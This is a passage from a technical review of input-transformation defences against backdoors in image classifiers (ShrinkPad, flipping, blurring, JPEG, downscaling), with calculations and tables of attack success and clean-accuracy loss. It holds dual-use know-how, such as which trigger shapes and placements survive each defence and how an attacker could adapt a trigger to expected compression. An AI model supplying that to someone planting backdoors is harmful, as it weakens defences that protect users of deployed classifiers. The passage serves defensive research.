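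This may be why the label-consistent attack withstood every strength of ShrinkPad better than BadNets did, although its trigger was much fainter and appeared in a tenth as many training images. With ShrinkPad-2 on VGG-19, for example, it succeeded 67.1% of the time and BadNets 22.7%. No experiment tested whether a single copy is enough to set off the backdoor. The low success rate under ShrinkPad-4 suggests that one copy often isn't enough, at least after that much shrinking.

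### Comparison with defences that change the network

Li and colleagues compared the transformations with three other defences:

- Fine-pruning removes neurons that contribute little on clean images.
- Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger, then changes the network so that it no longer responds to it.
- The auto-encoder defence passes each image through a second network trained to reproduce ordinary pictures.

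Fine-pruning, the auto-encoder and Neural Cleanse all reduced the success rate of BadNets and the Blended patch to 2.7% or less, about the same as Flip and ShrinkPad-4. For the label-consistent attack on ResNet-34, the success rate was 18.9% with fine-pruning, 4.8% with ShrinkPad-4, 2.1% with the auto-encoder and 1.4% with Neural Cleanse.

The defences differed much more in preparation time. On the same graphics card, fine-pruning took about 400 to 600 seconds, the auto-encoder about 2,000 and Neural Cleanse about 30,000 to 80,000, while the transformations needed no preparation. In the workshop version of their paper, Li and colleagues therefore recommend transformations as the first choice for customers of an online classifier.

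### A universal perturbation as the trigger

In another test, Li and colleagues replaced the patch with a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that causes a normally trained network to mislabel many different images. They computed it from a network without a backdoor and used it as the trigger in a BadNets-type attack. The pattern looks like noise rather than a compact square. Without a defence, the attack success rate was 100%.

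| Defence | Attack success on VGG-19 | Attack success on ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 0% | 1.6% |
| Neural Cleanse | 100% | 100% |
| Auto-encoder | 11.6% | 4.5% |
| Flip | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| ShrinkPad-4 | 12.4% | 6.2% |

Neural Cleanse stopped none of the attacks. Li and colleagues suggest that it could not reconstruct the trigger because noise is much harder to reconstruct than a small square. Fine-pruning stopped nearly all attacks but reduced clean accuracy on VGG-19 from 89.9% to 46.9%. Li and colleagues explain that fine-pruning relies on the backdoor using different neurons from normal recognition, which may not be true of a pattern computed from the effects of all neurons.

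A transformation does not have to find the trigger, so the trigger's shape does not cause this difficulty. In this test, attack success was lower with Flip than with the auto-encoder, but slightly higher with ShrinkPad-4 on both networks. Li and colleagues' conclusion that their method has lower attack success than the auto-encoder is therefore true of Flip but not of ShrinkPad-4.

ShrinkPad-4 also did worse than Flip here, though it did far better than Flip against the label-consistent trigger. A possible reason is that, whatever the offset, one point of the image stays where it was and the pixels near it barely move. The shift a − kd/W is zero at d = aW/k, which is the centre of the image when the offset is two pixels in each direction. Everything within W/k = 8 pixels of the centre horizontally and vertically, a 16×16 block covering a quarter of the image, then moves by at most one pixel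 along each axis.

A small patch can lie entirely outside this block, but a trigger that covers the whole image always has some part inside it or at its edge. Enough of that trigger may therefore have survived ShrinkPad-4 to keep the attack working on some images. A flip moves almost every column much further and also reverses the pattern.

### Centred triggers, and fixed or random offsets

The same formula suggests that ShrinkPad is weaker against a trigger in the middle of the image. A patch at the centre moves by a − k/2 pixels along each axis, so ShrinkPad-4 shifts it by at most two pixels per axis, compared with up to four for a corner patch. The centre patch stays within one pixel of its original place along both axes in 9 of the 25 possible positions, compared with 4 of 25 for a corner patch. ShrinkPad-2 never moves a centre patch by more than one pixel along either axis.

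A flip doesn't move a centred patch, and if the pattern is symmetrical, it doesn't change the patch's appearance either. Rotation and scaling about the centre also leave the patch in place, so a random shift-rotate-scale operation depends mainly on the shift to move it.

Li and colleagues did not train a network on a centred trigger, so these are predictions from geometry. The BackdoorBox instructions describe ShrinkPad as a defence against triggers in the corners. A network might also tolerate shifts of a centred patch better, because the patch doesn't touch the edge of the image and the network has less information about the patch's exact position.

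A defender could also use the same offset for every image. If the shrunken image always goes in the top left of the canvas, ShrinkPad-4 leaves the last four rows and columns black, so no 3×3 patch from an incoming image can end up in the bottom right corner. But a trigger that belongs in the top left corner stays there. Placing the image in the middle moves all four corners by two pixels along each axis and leaves a centred trigger where it was.

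Random offsets avoid these permanent blind spots, but any of these patches will occasionally return to its trained position. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly gets a new offset each time. If each attempt has a 4% chance of returning the patch to its corner, the chance of this happening at least once in 25 attempts is 1 − 0.96²⁵, or about 64%. Even then, the attack may fail because the patch is smaller and blurred.

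Randomness has a different purpose against adversarial examples. An attacker can account for a known, fixed transformation when computing the alteration to an image, and random transformations are supposed to make this harder. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues concluded in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that such defences are flawed. A backdoor attacker who planted a static trigger before learning of the defence can't recompute it for each image, so a fixed shift can be enough to stop the trigger if it is large and in the right direction.

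Choosing the size at random can weaken the defence, because the shrink is often too small to stop the backdoor. Suppose a defender shrinks each CIFAR-10 image by one, two, three or four pixels with equal probability and then pads it. Averaging the four ShrinkPad results for BadNets gives an expected attack success rate of about 30% on VGG-19 and 20% on ResNet-34. Always shrinking by four pixels reduced the rate to 1.6% and 1.5%.

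### Why four pixels do less in a large image

ShrinkPad-4 also has 25 positions in a 256×256 image, so a corner patch still returns to its corner 4% of the time. The other 24 positions have less effect than on a CIFAR-10 image, because each moves the patch by only a small fraction of the image. A defender would have to shrink the larger image by 32 pixels in each dimension, to 224×224, to match the proportional reduction of a CIFAR-10 image.

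The size of the patch matters too, since a four-pixel shift moves the 9×9 patch that Yu and colleagues used by less than half its width. The table compares several strengths. The overlap is the average share of its original area that the patch still covers, taken over all offsets and ignoring the slight change in the patch's size.

| Image width | Patch | Shrink | Largest shift, share of image width | Largest shift, in patch widths | Average overlap |
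|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3×3 | 4 | 12.5% | 1.3 | 16% |
| 256 | 9×9 | 4 | 1.6% | 0.4 | 60% |
| 256 | 9×9 | 12 | 4.7% | 1.3 | 15% |
| 256 | 9×9 | 32 | 12.5% | 3.6 | 2% |

Relative to the patch, a shrink of 12 pixels matches the CIFAR-10 test. Relative to the image, it takes a shrink of 32 pixels. The two measures can differ even more for a different patch. One BackdoorBox example puts a translucent 3×3 patch in the corner of a 224×224 image. ShrinkPad-4 can move that patch by more than its own width, as it can on CIFAR-10, but the shift is less than 2% of the image's width. A shrink of 28 pixels would match the CIFAR-10 test relative to the image.

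Li and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10 images, so their results don't establish which measure predicts attack success. Large images may need a stronger shrink, because a standard ResNet for large photographs reduces the resolution fourfold in its first few layers, which turns a four-pixel shift into a shift of one position. ResNets for CIFAR-10 usually keep the full resolution in those layers, so the same shift still moves the trigger four positions.

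Interpolation also changes the patch less when the shrink is small relative to the image. When the image shrinks from 256 to 252 pixels, the innermost pixels of the 9×9 patch take about 14% of their value from the neighbouring picture along each axis, and pixels nearer the corner mix even less. The patch ends up about 8.9 pixels wide. With a shrink of 32 pixels, it would be about 7.9 pixels wide, and a fine pattern inside it would lose roughly one row and one column.

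Larger images also need a wider border when they are shrunk by the same proportion. Shrinking a 256×256 image to 224×224 leaves 23% of the canvas black, the same share as ShrinkPad-4 on CIFAR-10. Miah and Bi blame this padding for ShrinkPad's loss of clean accuracy.

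## How do blurring, downscaling and JPEG compression weaken a trigger?

Blurring, downscaling and JPEG compression remove fine detail from the whole image. They can erase a trigger made of fine detail, but they do much less to one that is large, solid or smooth. Unlike flipping and ShrinkPad, they leave the trigger in place.

### Spatial frequency

The spatial frequency of a pattern is the number of times it repeats per pixel along a row or column. A wave of brightness that takes 32 pixels to go from light to dark and back has a frequency of 1/32 and looks like gentle shading. The SIG trigger has six waves across a 32-pixel image, so its frequency is 6/32, or about 0.19. The highest frequency a grid of pixels can hold is 0.5, where light and dark pixels alternate. A one-pixel checkerboard alternates like this in both directions, and Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used one as a trigger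 in *Checkerboard*.

A solid square consists mainly of low frequencies, with some high ones that make its edges sharp. Random noise contains all frequencies in about equal amounts. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* notes that natural images hold most of their energy in the low frequencies. A defender can therefore discard the highest ones and still have a recognisable picture.

### Gaussian blur

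A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights shrink with distance r in proportion to exp(−r²/2σ²), so a larger σ gives a stronger blur. With σ of about 0.85 pixels and a 3×3 neighbourhood, the weights are:

(1 2 1; 2 4 2; 1 2 1) / 16

Suppose a trigger adds a one-pixel checkerboard to the image, raising every second pixel by A and lowering the others by A. Around a raised pixel, the four nearest neighbours are lowered and the four diagonal ones are raised. After the blur, the trigger's contribution at that pixel is (4A − 4 × 2A + 4 × A)/16 = 0, and the same happens at a lowered pixel. The blur therefore removes the checkerboard completely, whatever the value of A, except possibly at the image's borders.

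A solid 3×3 patch keeps much more of its contrast. Its centre pixel keeps its full difference from the background because all nine weights fall on the patch. The middle pixel of each side keeps 12/16 of the difference, or 75%, and each corner keeps 9/16, or 56%. After blurring, a white patch on a grey background of brightness 100 has a centre of 255, sides of about 216 and corners of about 187.

The same blur should be far more effective against a patch with a fine pattern than against a solid one of the same size. Take a 3×3 patch of alternating black and white pixels, with white in the centre and corners, on the same grey background. The blur changes the pixel values to about 128 in the centre, 121 at the sides and 123 in the corners. The contrast inside the patch drops from 255 levels to 7, leaving only a faint grey smudge.

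These weights multiply the strength of vertical stripes of frequency f by cos²(πf). The SIG stripes keep 69% of their strength, so this blur alone is unlikely to stop them.

### Median filtering

A 3×3 median filter sorts the nine values in each neighbourhood and keeps the middle one. It removes an isolated bright pixel completely, because eight of the nine values there belong to the background. Unlike a blur, it tends to keep edges sharp.

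A 3×3 median filter leaves a checkerboard trigger on a flat background unchanged, except possibly at the image's border. The neighbourhood of a raised pixel contains five raised pixels and four lowered ones, so the median is the raised value, and the reverse is true for a lowered pixel.

A solid 3×3 patch becomes a plus sign because it loses its four corners, where only four of the nine values belong to the patch. The alternating patch shrinks to a single white pixel. A solid 2×2 patch vanishes because each of its pixels has only four patch values in its neighbourhood. These results hold away from the image's border. In a corner of the image, they depend on how the filter fills in the missing neighbours. If it repeats the outermost pixels, three of the four pixels in a 2×2 corner patch survive.

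### Shrinking and enlarging

Downscaling an image and then upscaling it to its original size adds no border, so unlike ShrinkPad, it leaves the trigger where it was. When bilinear interpolation halves a 32×32 image, each new pixel is the average of a 2×2 block of old ones. A one-pixel checkerboard trigger raises two of the four pixels in each block and lowers the other two, so averaging cancels the pattern, and upscaling can't restore it.

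Whether a checkerboard of 2×2-pixel squares survives depends on its position. If the squares line up with the blocks, shrinking preserves the pattern at full strength, and bilinear enlargement then reduces it to a quarter of that strength. If the squares are offset by one pixel, the pattern disappears.

A solid 3×3 patch in the bottom right corner does not line up with the blocks either, because three is odd. After the image is halved and enlarged, the patch's outermost pixel keeps its full difference from the background, while its innermost pixel keeps only 39% of it. The patch is still visible but blends into the surrounding image.

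### How JPEG works

JPEG treats high and low frequencies differently by design. The usual form of the method works like this:

1. **Colour conversion.** The encoder converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels. Many programs also halve the width and height of the colour channels.
2. **Blocks.** It divides each channel into blocks of 8×8 pixels and subtracts 128 from every value. The brightness channel of a CIFAR-10 image has 16 blocks.
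3. **Discrete cosine transform.** It rewrites each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a uniform block to a pattern that alternates at nearly every step in both directions. Each pattern gets a coefficient, which is a number that gives its strength.
4. **Division and rounding.** It divides each coefficient by a step size from a table and rounds the result to a whole number. This step discards most of the information.
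5. **Decoding.** The decoder multiplies the whole numbers by the same step sizes, adds the wave patterns together and converts the result back to red, green and blue.

If f(x, y) is the value of a pixel after subtracting 128, the transform computes:

F(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σ f(x, y) cos((2x + 1)uπ/16) cos((2y + 1)vπ/16)

The sum runs over all 64 pixels, with x and y from 0 to 7. C(0) is 1/√2, and C(1) to C(7) are 1. The indices u and v also run from 0 to 7 and give the horizontal and vertical frequency.

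At quality 50, the commonly used brightness table has steps of 10 to 16 for the lowest frequencies and 99 for the highest horizontal and vertical frequency combined. A coefficient smaller than half its step rounds to zero. Quality 75 roughly halves all the steps, and quality 95 reduces them to about a tenth.

### A checkerboard and a bright patch in one JPEG block

JPEG compression can completely remove a one-pixel checkerboard of strength 7 from a flat grey block. About two thirds of the checkerboard's energy (the sum of its squared coefficients) is in the highest-frequency coefficient, F(7, 7). This coefficient is 6.57 times the checkerboard's strength, or about 46. Dividing it by the step of 99 gives 0.46, which rounds to zero. The next largest coefficients are about 16, with steps of 92 and 100, so they also round to zero. The checkerboard's other coefficients do too, and the decoder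 receives a flat grey block.

At strength 8, the main coefficient is 52.5. Dividing by 99 gives 0.53, which rounds to 1, and the decoder multiplies this by 99, nearly doubling the original coefficient. The decoded pattern still alternates from pixel to pixel, but its strength ranges from about 1 level at the corners of the block to about 24 near the centre. On a flat background, quality 50 therefore erases the checkerboard up to strength 7 and distorts it above that. In a photograph, the block's own detail adds to or subtracts from the coefficient, so this limit varies from block to block.

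If a block has a solid white 3×3 patch in its bottom right corner and its other pixels have brightness 100, four of the 64 coefficients, all at the lowest frequencies, hold 71% of the patch's strength. One of the four records the block's average brightness. The other three are about 217, −195 and −195. JPEG rounds them to multiples of 12, 11 and 12, so the decoder recovers 216, −198 and −192, all within 2% of the original values. Many high-frequency coefficients become zero, which softens the patch's edges, but the corner remains bright.

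JPEG compression also greatly weakens random noise. The transform spreads the noise evenly over the 64 coefficients, so noise with a standard deviation of 10 levels gives each coefficient a typical size of about 10. A coefficient of that size rounds to zero unless its step is 20 or less, and only 14 of the 64 steps are that small.

### Measured effects of JPEG on three triggers

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured this difference between triggers in *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*. They backdoored a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a VGG-16 on 224×224-pixel photographs of faces, with poisoning rates of 8% and 4%. The triggers were random noise, the word "TEST" and a TrojanNN trigger, which is a pattern that the attacker computes from a network to strongly activate particular neurons. The table shows attack success, in percent, before and after JPEG compression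 at quality 50.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | Faces, before | Faces, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 100 | 6.6 | 100 | 11.5 |
| "TEST" | 99.8 | 85.6 | 99.8 | 96.1 |
| TrojanNN | 100 | 54.7 | 99.8 | 96.6 |

JPEG compression nearly stopped the noise trigger but had little effect on the word trigger. It lowered the success rate to below 10% only for the noise trigger on CIFAR-10, though the abstract gives this result for a "common backdoor attack". On the face images, the noise trigger still succeeded slightly more than 10% of the time, and the other two triggers succeeded more than 96% of the time.

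Results for TrojanNN differed most between the two datasets, possibly because of image size. JPEG blocks are always 8×8 pixels, so if a trigger grows with the image, its details cover more pixels and have lower frequencies. The networks and poisoning rates also differed, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of image size.

On CIFAR-10, the noise trigger's attack success rate was similar under other compression formats, at 6.2% with JPEG 2000 and 4.0% with WebP. TrojanNN succeeded more often with these formats, at 79.8% and 75.4%, than with JPEG. The formats' quality settings aren't equivalent, so these figures can't establish which format is the better defence. In object detection, where a network locates objects as well as naming them, *BadDet+* (2026) found that JPEG reduced attack success only modestly and greatly reduced detection accuracy.

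### Why the checkerboard is easy to learn and easy to filter

Yang and colleagues chose the checkerboard because it differs as much as possible from ordinary images. Their attack is label-consistent, so the pattern had to stand out from the images' own features even if only a few training images contained it.

They measured how far a trigger shifts an image relative to the natural variation between images. Computing this exactly would require the statistics of the training set, so they assumed only that neighbouring pixels in natural images tend to be alike. Maximising the measure then mainly means maximising the sum of (g_i − g_j)² over all neighbouring pairs, where g_i is the trigger's value at pixel i, between −1 and 1. Each term is largest when one pixel is 1 and the other is −1. The checkerboard achieves this for every horizontal and vertical pair.

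Yang and colleagues added a checkerboard of strength 10 to just 20 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and the attack succeeded 95.7% of the time. With the same strength and number of images, random noise succeeded 0.6% of the time and a checkerboard of 2×2 squares 33.9%. Natural images contain very little of the first checkerboard's frequency, which makes the trigger easy to learn but also lets a defender remove that frequency without changing the images much.

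### The checkerboard under blur and averaging

Yang and colleagues tested several filters. The next table also includes averaging, or mean filtering, which weights every pixel in the neighbourhood equally. The second column, calculated from the filter weights, shows how much of the checkerboard each filter leaves. The last two columns give attack success on CIFAR-10 for test triggers of strength 10 and 20. All the training triggers had strength 10.

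| Filter | Checkerboard left | Success, strength 10 | Success, strength 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian 3×3, σ = 0.5 | 33% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Averaging 3×3 | 11% | 65.1% | 88.6% |
| Gaussian 3×3, σ = 2 | 8% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Averaging 5×5 | 4% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Gaussian 3×3, σ = 1 | 1% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Attack success largely follows how much of the checkerboard is left. A blur with σ = 1 removes more of the pattern than one with σ = 2 because, in a 3×3 neighbourhood, a large σ makes the weights nearly equal, and equal weights do not cancel a checkerboard completely.

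Leaving less of the trigger doesn't always make the attack less successful. A Gaussian blur with σ = 2 reduces a test trigger of strength 20 to about 1.5 levels, and the attack almost always fails. Averaging over 3×3 pixels reduces a trigger of strength 10 to only 1.1 levels, yet the attack succeeds on most images.

The most likely explanation is that Yang and colleagues also filtered the training images, although they don't say so. The stronger blur would then have kept the network from learning the trigger, so making the trigger stronger at test time would not help. The network's clean accuracy of 88.4% under 5×5 averaging also suggests this, since that is high for a network trained only on sharp 32×32 images. These results may therefore overstate how well a filter works on a network that already has the backdoor.

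The pattern was similar on 224×224 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, with a trigger of strength 16 in 520 training images. The attack succeeded 83.8% of the time without a filter, 80.3% with σ = 0.5, 12.5% with σ = 1 and 9.7% with σ = 2.

### The checkerboard under JPEG and frequency removal

JPEG compression stopped the checkerboard at three of the four quality settings that Yang and colleagues tried. They also tested a checkerboard of 2×2 squares, with 100 poisoned images instead of 20. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on CIFAR-10 for test triggers of strength 10 and 20. The second column shows the strongest one-pixel checkerboard that JPEG should erase on a flat background, calculated from JPEG's standard brightness table.

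| Quality | Strongest pattern erased | One-pixel squares | 2×2 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 0.9 / 1.0 | 3.1 / 52.7 |
| 75 | 3 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 23.9 / 94.6 |
| 85 | 2 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 47.5 / 98.4 |
| 95 | none | 44.8 / 89.2 | 52.8 / 98.0 |

Rounding alone does not explain the results for one-pixel squares. A checkerboard of strength 10 is above the limit at every quality, and one of strength 20 is far above it. At quality 85, the main coefficient of the weaker trigger is about 66 and JPEG stores it as 60, so most of the pattern should remain. Even so, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time.

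Compressing the training images would not explain this either, because the trigger should survive that compression too. Programs can use different quantization tables for the same quality setting, and the ones in this experiment may have been coarser. The network may also be sensitive to the way JPEG distorts the pattern. JPEG stopped this attack in the experiment, but the reason remains unclear.

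The 2×2 squares fit the theory better. Their strength lies mainly in the middle frequencies, where JPEG's quantization steps are smaller. On a flat background, JPEG compression at quality 50 should erase them only up to strength 3. An attacker who expects compression can therefore choose a coarser pattern, but must poison more images.

Yang and colleagues also removed high frequencies directly. They applied the cosine transform to the whole image instead of 8×8 blocks, set a square of the highest-frequency coefficients to zero and converted the image back. A 32×32 image has 1,024 coefficients per channel. Removing the four with the highest frequencies reduced attack success to 47.6%, and removing the top 16 reduced it to 1.2%. By calculation, those four hold about 66% of the checkerboard's strength and the 16 hold about 81%. The attack with 2×2 squares still succeeded 51.5% of the time after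 the same 16 coefficients were removed.

A defender who knows the exact trigger can try to subtract it. Yang and colleagues estimated how much checkerboard each image contained and removed that amount. Attack success on CIFAR-10 fell only to 50.0%, and doubling the strength of the test trigger raised it to 89.2%. The defence subtracts the same amount across the whole image, but the trigger is weaker in very dark and very bright areas because a black pixel can't become darker or a white one brighter. This mismatch leaves a trace of the pattern, which may partly explain why attack success didn't fall further.

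### Ten transformations compared

Miah and Bi compared ten operations before designing their Lite-BD defence. They backdoored ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with five attacks: BadNets, Blended, WaNet, SIG and BppAttack. For each attack, they measured attack success and clean accuracy on 100 random images, with and without the trigger.

Most of the operations included a second step to undo some of the damage:

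- halving the image with bilinear interpolation, then enlarging it again
- blurring with a 5×5 Gaussian kernel, then sharpening
- adding random noise, then removing noise
- rotating by 15 degrees, then rotating back
- cropping, then restoring the original size
- JPEG compression at quality 50
- median filtering
- elastic deformation, which stretches parts of the image
- a change of perspective
- random changes of colour

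Shrinking an image to half its size and then enlarging it reduced attack success most on average. Blurring the image and then sharpening it came second. JPEG compression, median filtering and the other six methods ranked lower.

The test used only 100 images, so a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and the ranking of operations with similar results is uncertain. Miah and Bi also tested each operation at only one strength. Halving the width and height discards three quarters of the pixels, while JPEG at quality 50 usually leaves a picture that looks much like the original. A lower JPEG quality or a smaller reduction in size might have changed the order. The average also depends on which attacks were tested, and none of these five uses a trigger designed to be smooth.

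A larger test of Lite-BD's first stage shows why that matters. This stage shrinks the image by a random factor and uses a pretrained neural network to enlarge it. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images per attack, it reduced attack success to the following rates:

| Attack | Before | After shrinking and enlarging |
|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | 100% | 2.4% |
| Blended | 99.9% | 3.8% |
| BadNets, 6×6 patch | 100% | 4.0% |
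| WaNet | 100% | 6.6% |
| Low-frequency trigger | 99.7% | 94.4% |
| SIG | 99.9% | 95.3% |

The two triggers that survived, SIG and the low-frequency trigger from *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, cover the whole image and change gradually across it. Miah and Bi attribute SIG's survival to high-frequency components spread over the image. But SIG usually has six waves, so its stripe pattern takes more than five pixels to repeat on CIFAR-10, which is coarse enough to remain visible in a smaller image.

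ShrinkPad both moves a patch and changes its appearance. The BadNets result shows that changing the appearance can be enough without moving the patch, since the patch stayed in its corner and the attack still failed 96% of the time. This does not prove that interpolation alone would be enough, because the enlarging network fills in detail it has learned from ordinary pictures and may redraw the patch.

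### When the training images are compressed too

A transformation defence acts on a network that has already learned the trigger. Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, studied what happens when images are compressed before training. They point out that people usually store and share image collections as compressed files. In their experiments, the attacker adds triggers to some of the images, and the whole collection is then compressed. The victim trains a network on the decoded images, and the test images go through the same compression.

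The experiments covered BppAttack, WaNet and FTrojan, the frequency-domain attack by Wang, Yao and colleagues, with all images resized to 64×64 pixels. The main results use a learned codec, a neural network trained to compress and restore images. The tests were repeated with ordinary JPEG. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, on CIFAR-10 for two kinds of network.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | ResNet-18, learned codec | ResNet-18, JPEG | MobileNetV2, learned codec | MobileNetV2, JPEG |
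|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | 5% | 12.5 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 11.3 |
| BppAttack | 20% | 44.2 | 43.9 | 13.1 | 13.0 |
| WaNet | 10% | 77.6 | 73.3 | 16.7 | 17.4 |

FTrojan failed on both networks. A network without any backdoor would show a success rate of about 10% if the count includes test images that already belong to the attacker's class. JPEG's handling of colour may explain the failure, since FTrojan hides its changes in the colour channels. JPEG often halves the resolution of those channels, and at quality 50 the usual colour quantisation table uses a coarse step of 99 for 51 of the 64 coefficients.

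WaNet held up best on ResNet-18. Li, Chen and Chen suggest that its trigger, a slight warp of the image, is less sensitive to compression because it shifts content instead of adding fine detail. This advantage almost disappeared on MobileNetV2, where the attack's success rate dropped to 16.7%. The result therefore depends on the network as well as on how much of the trigger survives.

These experiments test whether an attacker can plant a backdoor. If compression erases the trigger from the training images, nothing distinguishes a truck labelled "deer" from the correctly labelled trucks. The network then can't learn the backdoor, so even an intact trigger would fail after training. The poisoned images only add wrong labels, which can reduce accuracy. With BppAttack, ResNet-18 labelled 88.0% of clean images correctly, compared with 93.6% after training on unpoisoned images.

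If the success rate is low in this setting, the network may never have learned the trigger, or it may have learned a weak version that compression then removed from the test images. Li, Chen and Chen could have distinguished these cases by testing the same networks with uncompressed triggers, but their main comparison compresses both the training and test images.

High success rates also need careful interpretation, because a network trained on compressed triggers learns what they look like after compression and is then tested on triggers compressed the same way. WaNet's 77.6% therefore doesn't show that a network trained on uncompressed images would respond to a compressed warp, since that network would have learned a slightly different trigger.

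Someone who trains a network on a downloaded collection can compress every picture first, which may prevent the backdoor from forming, but someone who buys a finished network can only compress the images they send to it. The results of Xue and colleagues are the better guide for the buyer, because their ordinary backdoored networks had learned the triggers from uncompressed images.

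## How much clean accuracy do the transformations cost on small and large images?

The defender has to transform every image, so most of the mistakes a transformation causes are on harmless images. Reported losses of clean accuracy range from 0.3 percentage points for a flip on CIFAR-10 to 85 points for ShrinkPad on traffic signs. Image size explains part of this range, but the network's training and the strength of the transformation appear to matter more.

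### Flip and ShrinkPad side by side

Li and colleagues, who tested eight backdoored networks, report the smallest losses on CIFAR-10. Flip lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 points. ShrinkPad-4 lowered it by 2.5 to 4.3 points on the six networks with a patch or label-consistent trigger, and by 2.4 and 4.9 points on the two whose trigger was a universal perturbation. VGG-19 lost more accuracy than ResNet-34 with ShrinkPad-4 under every attack, so the loss also depends on the network.

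Three papers from 2026 report much larger losses for ShrinkPad, which each paper tested on several datasets for comparison with its own defence. Two are by Yu and colleagues and by Miah and Bi. The third, *Beyond Small Patches* by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), used CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224×224 pixels and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. That subset is probably Imagenette, since it has the same number of training images (9,469) and validation images (3,925).

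The table gives average clean accuracy before and after the transformation, except for Li and colleagues, where it gives the range over all eight networks. A dash means the detail isn't in the paper's main text.

| Source | Images | Network | Crops in training | Transformation | Clean accuracy, % | Loss, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 32×32 | VGG-19, ResNet-34 | Up to 4 pixels | Flip | 89.9–94.1 → 88.9–93.6 | 0.3–1.0 |
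| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 32×32 | VGG-19, ResNet-34 | Up to 4 pixels | ShrinkPad-4 | 89.9–94.1 → 85.0–91.5 | 2.4–4.9 |
| Yu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 32×32 | ResNet-34 | – | ShrinkPad, size – | 89.4 → 65.3 | 24.1 |
| Yu and colleagues | GTSRB, 32×32 | ResNet-34 | – | ShrinkPad, size – | 98.1 → 51.4 | 46.6 |
| Yu and colleagues | Imagenette, 256×256 | ResNet-34 | – | ShrinkPad, size – | 86.2 → 77.8 | 8.4 |
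| Yu and colleagues | Caltech101 | CLIP | – | ShrinkPad, size – | 92.0 → 91.7 | 0.3 |
| Yu and colleagues | OxfordPets | CLIP | – | ShrinkPad, size – | 96.0 → 93.4 | 2.6 |
| Miah and Bi | CIFAR-10, 32×32 | ResNet-18 | – | ShrinkPad, size – | 93.3 → 69.6 | 23.7 |
| Miah and Bi | Fashion-MNIST, 28×28 | ResNet-18 | – | ShrinkPad, size – | 93.7 → 28.1 | 65.6 |
| Miah and Bi | GTSRB | VGG-11 | – | ShrinkPad, size – | 93.3 → 8.2 | 85.1 |
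| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | CIFAR-10, enlarged to 224×224 | ResNet-50 | – | ShrinkPad, size – | 91.9 → 73.3 | 18.6 |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | ImageNet-10, 256×256 | ResNet-50 | – | ShrinkPad, size – | 81.6 → 63.0 | 18.6 |

CLIP is a large network trained on images paired with captions. Caltech101 contains pictures of about a hundred kinds of object, and OxfordPets contains pictures of cat and dog breeds. For the other three datasets of Yu and colleagues, the averages before the defence include a network without a backdoor. Including it changes the averages by at most 0.2 points.

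The lowest accuracies are close to what guessing would achieve. About 5.7% of the GTSRB test images belong to the class that Yu and colleagues chose as the attacker's label, so always predicting that class would score about 5.7%. In Miah and Bi's tests, VGG-11 averaged 8.2% after ShrinkPad. On Fashion-MNIST, one of their networks scored 7.0%, below the 10% expected from random answers. These results suggest an extreme setting or a fault in the setup rather than the usual loss of accuracy from shrinking an image slightly.

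### Why the losses differ so much

The papers explain little about why clean accuracy falls. Miah and Bi blame the padding but don't test it separately. Yu and colleagues note that padding adds black regions to the image. The explanations below are mostly inferences from the published numbers.

#### Crops during training

Li and colleagues trained their networks on random crops, so the networks learned to recognise objects that had moved by up to four pixels. If the padding was black, as is usual, an average crop had about 2.2 black columns and 2.2 black rows, and the networks also learned to ignore black strips at the edge. ShrinkPad-4 produces similar shifts and strips. The main difference is that it also shrinks the object by an eighth and blurs it somewhat.

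Some results from Yu and colleagues support this explanation. Four of their five backdoored CIFAR-10 networks were about 88% accurate before the defence, compared with 93% to 94% for the same type of network in most of Li and colleagues' tests. Training without crops and flips typically produces a gap of this size. These four networks lost 29 to 30 points under ShrinkPad.

The fifth network had a backdoor called PhysicalBA, where the attacker randomly transforms images during training so that the trigger still works after being photographed. This network was 94.6% accurate without a defence and 91.5% with ShrinkPad. The loss of 3.1 points is consistent with Li and colleagues' results. Its higher accuracy before the defence suggests that the training had transformed clean images as well as triggered ones.

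The pattern was the same on Imagenette, where the PhysicalBA network lost 0.5 points and the others lost 8.5 to 12.8. It did not hold on GTSRB, where the PhysicalBA network lost 54 points. Before the defence, that network was no more accurate than the others. ShrinkPad also stopped its trigger, but largely failed to stop the PhysicalBA trigger on the other two datasets. The GTSRB network may therefore never have learned to handle shrunken images.

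Crops can't fully explain these results. Most of Miah and Bi's CIFAR-10 networks were 94% to 95% accurate before the defence. Yang and colleagues report similar accuracy for the same type of network, ResNet-18, trained with standard spatial augmentation. Miah and Bi therefore probably used augmentation too, yet ShrinkPad reduced their networks' accuracy by an average of 23.7 points.

#### Shrink size

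A stronger shrink could plausibly explain those losses. None of the three 2026 papers gives the size of the shrink in pixels in its main text, but a measurement by Yu and colleagues hints at a large one. They compared each processed image with the original using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is lower when the pixels differ more. ShrinkPad averaged 8.4 decibels on clean images, equivalent to a typical difference of about 97 brightness levels out of 255.

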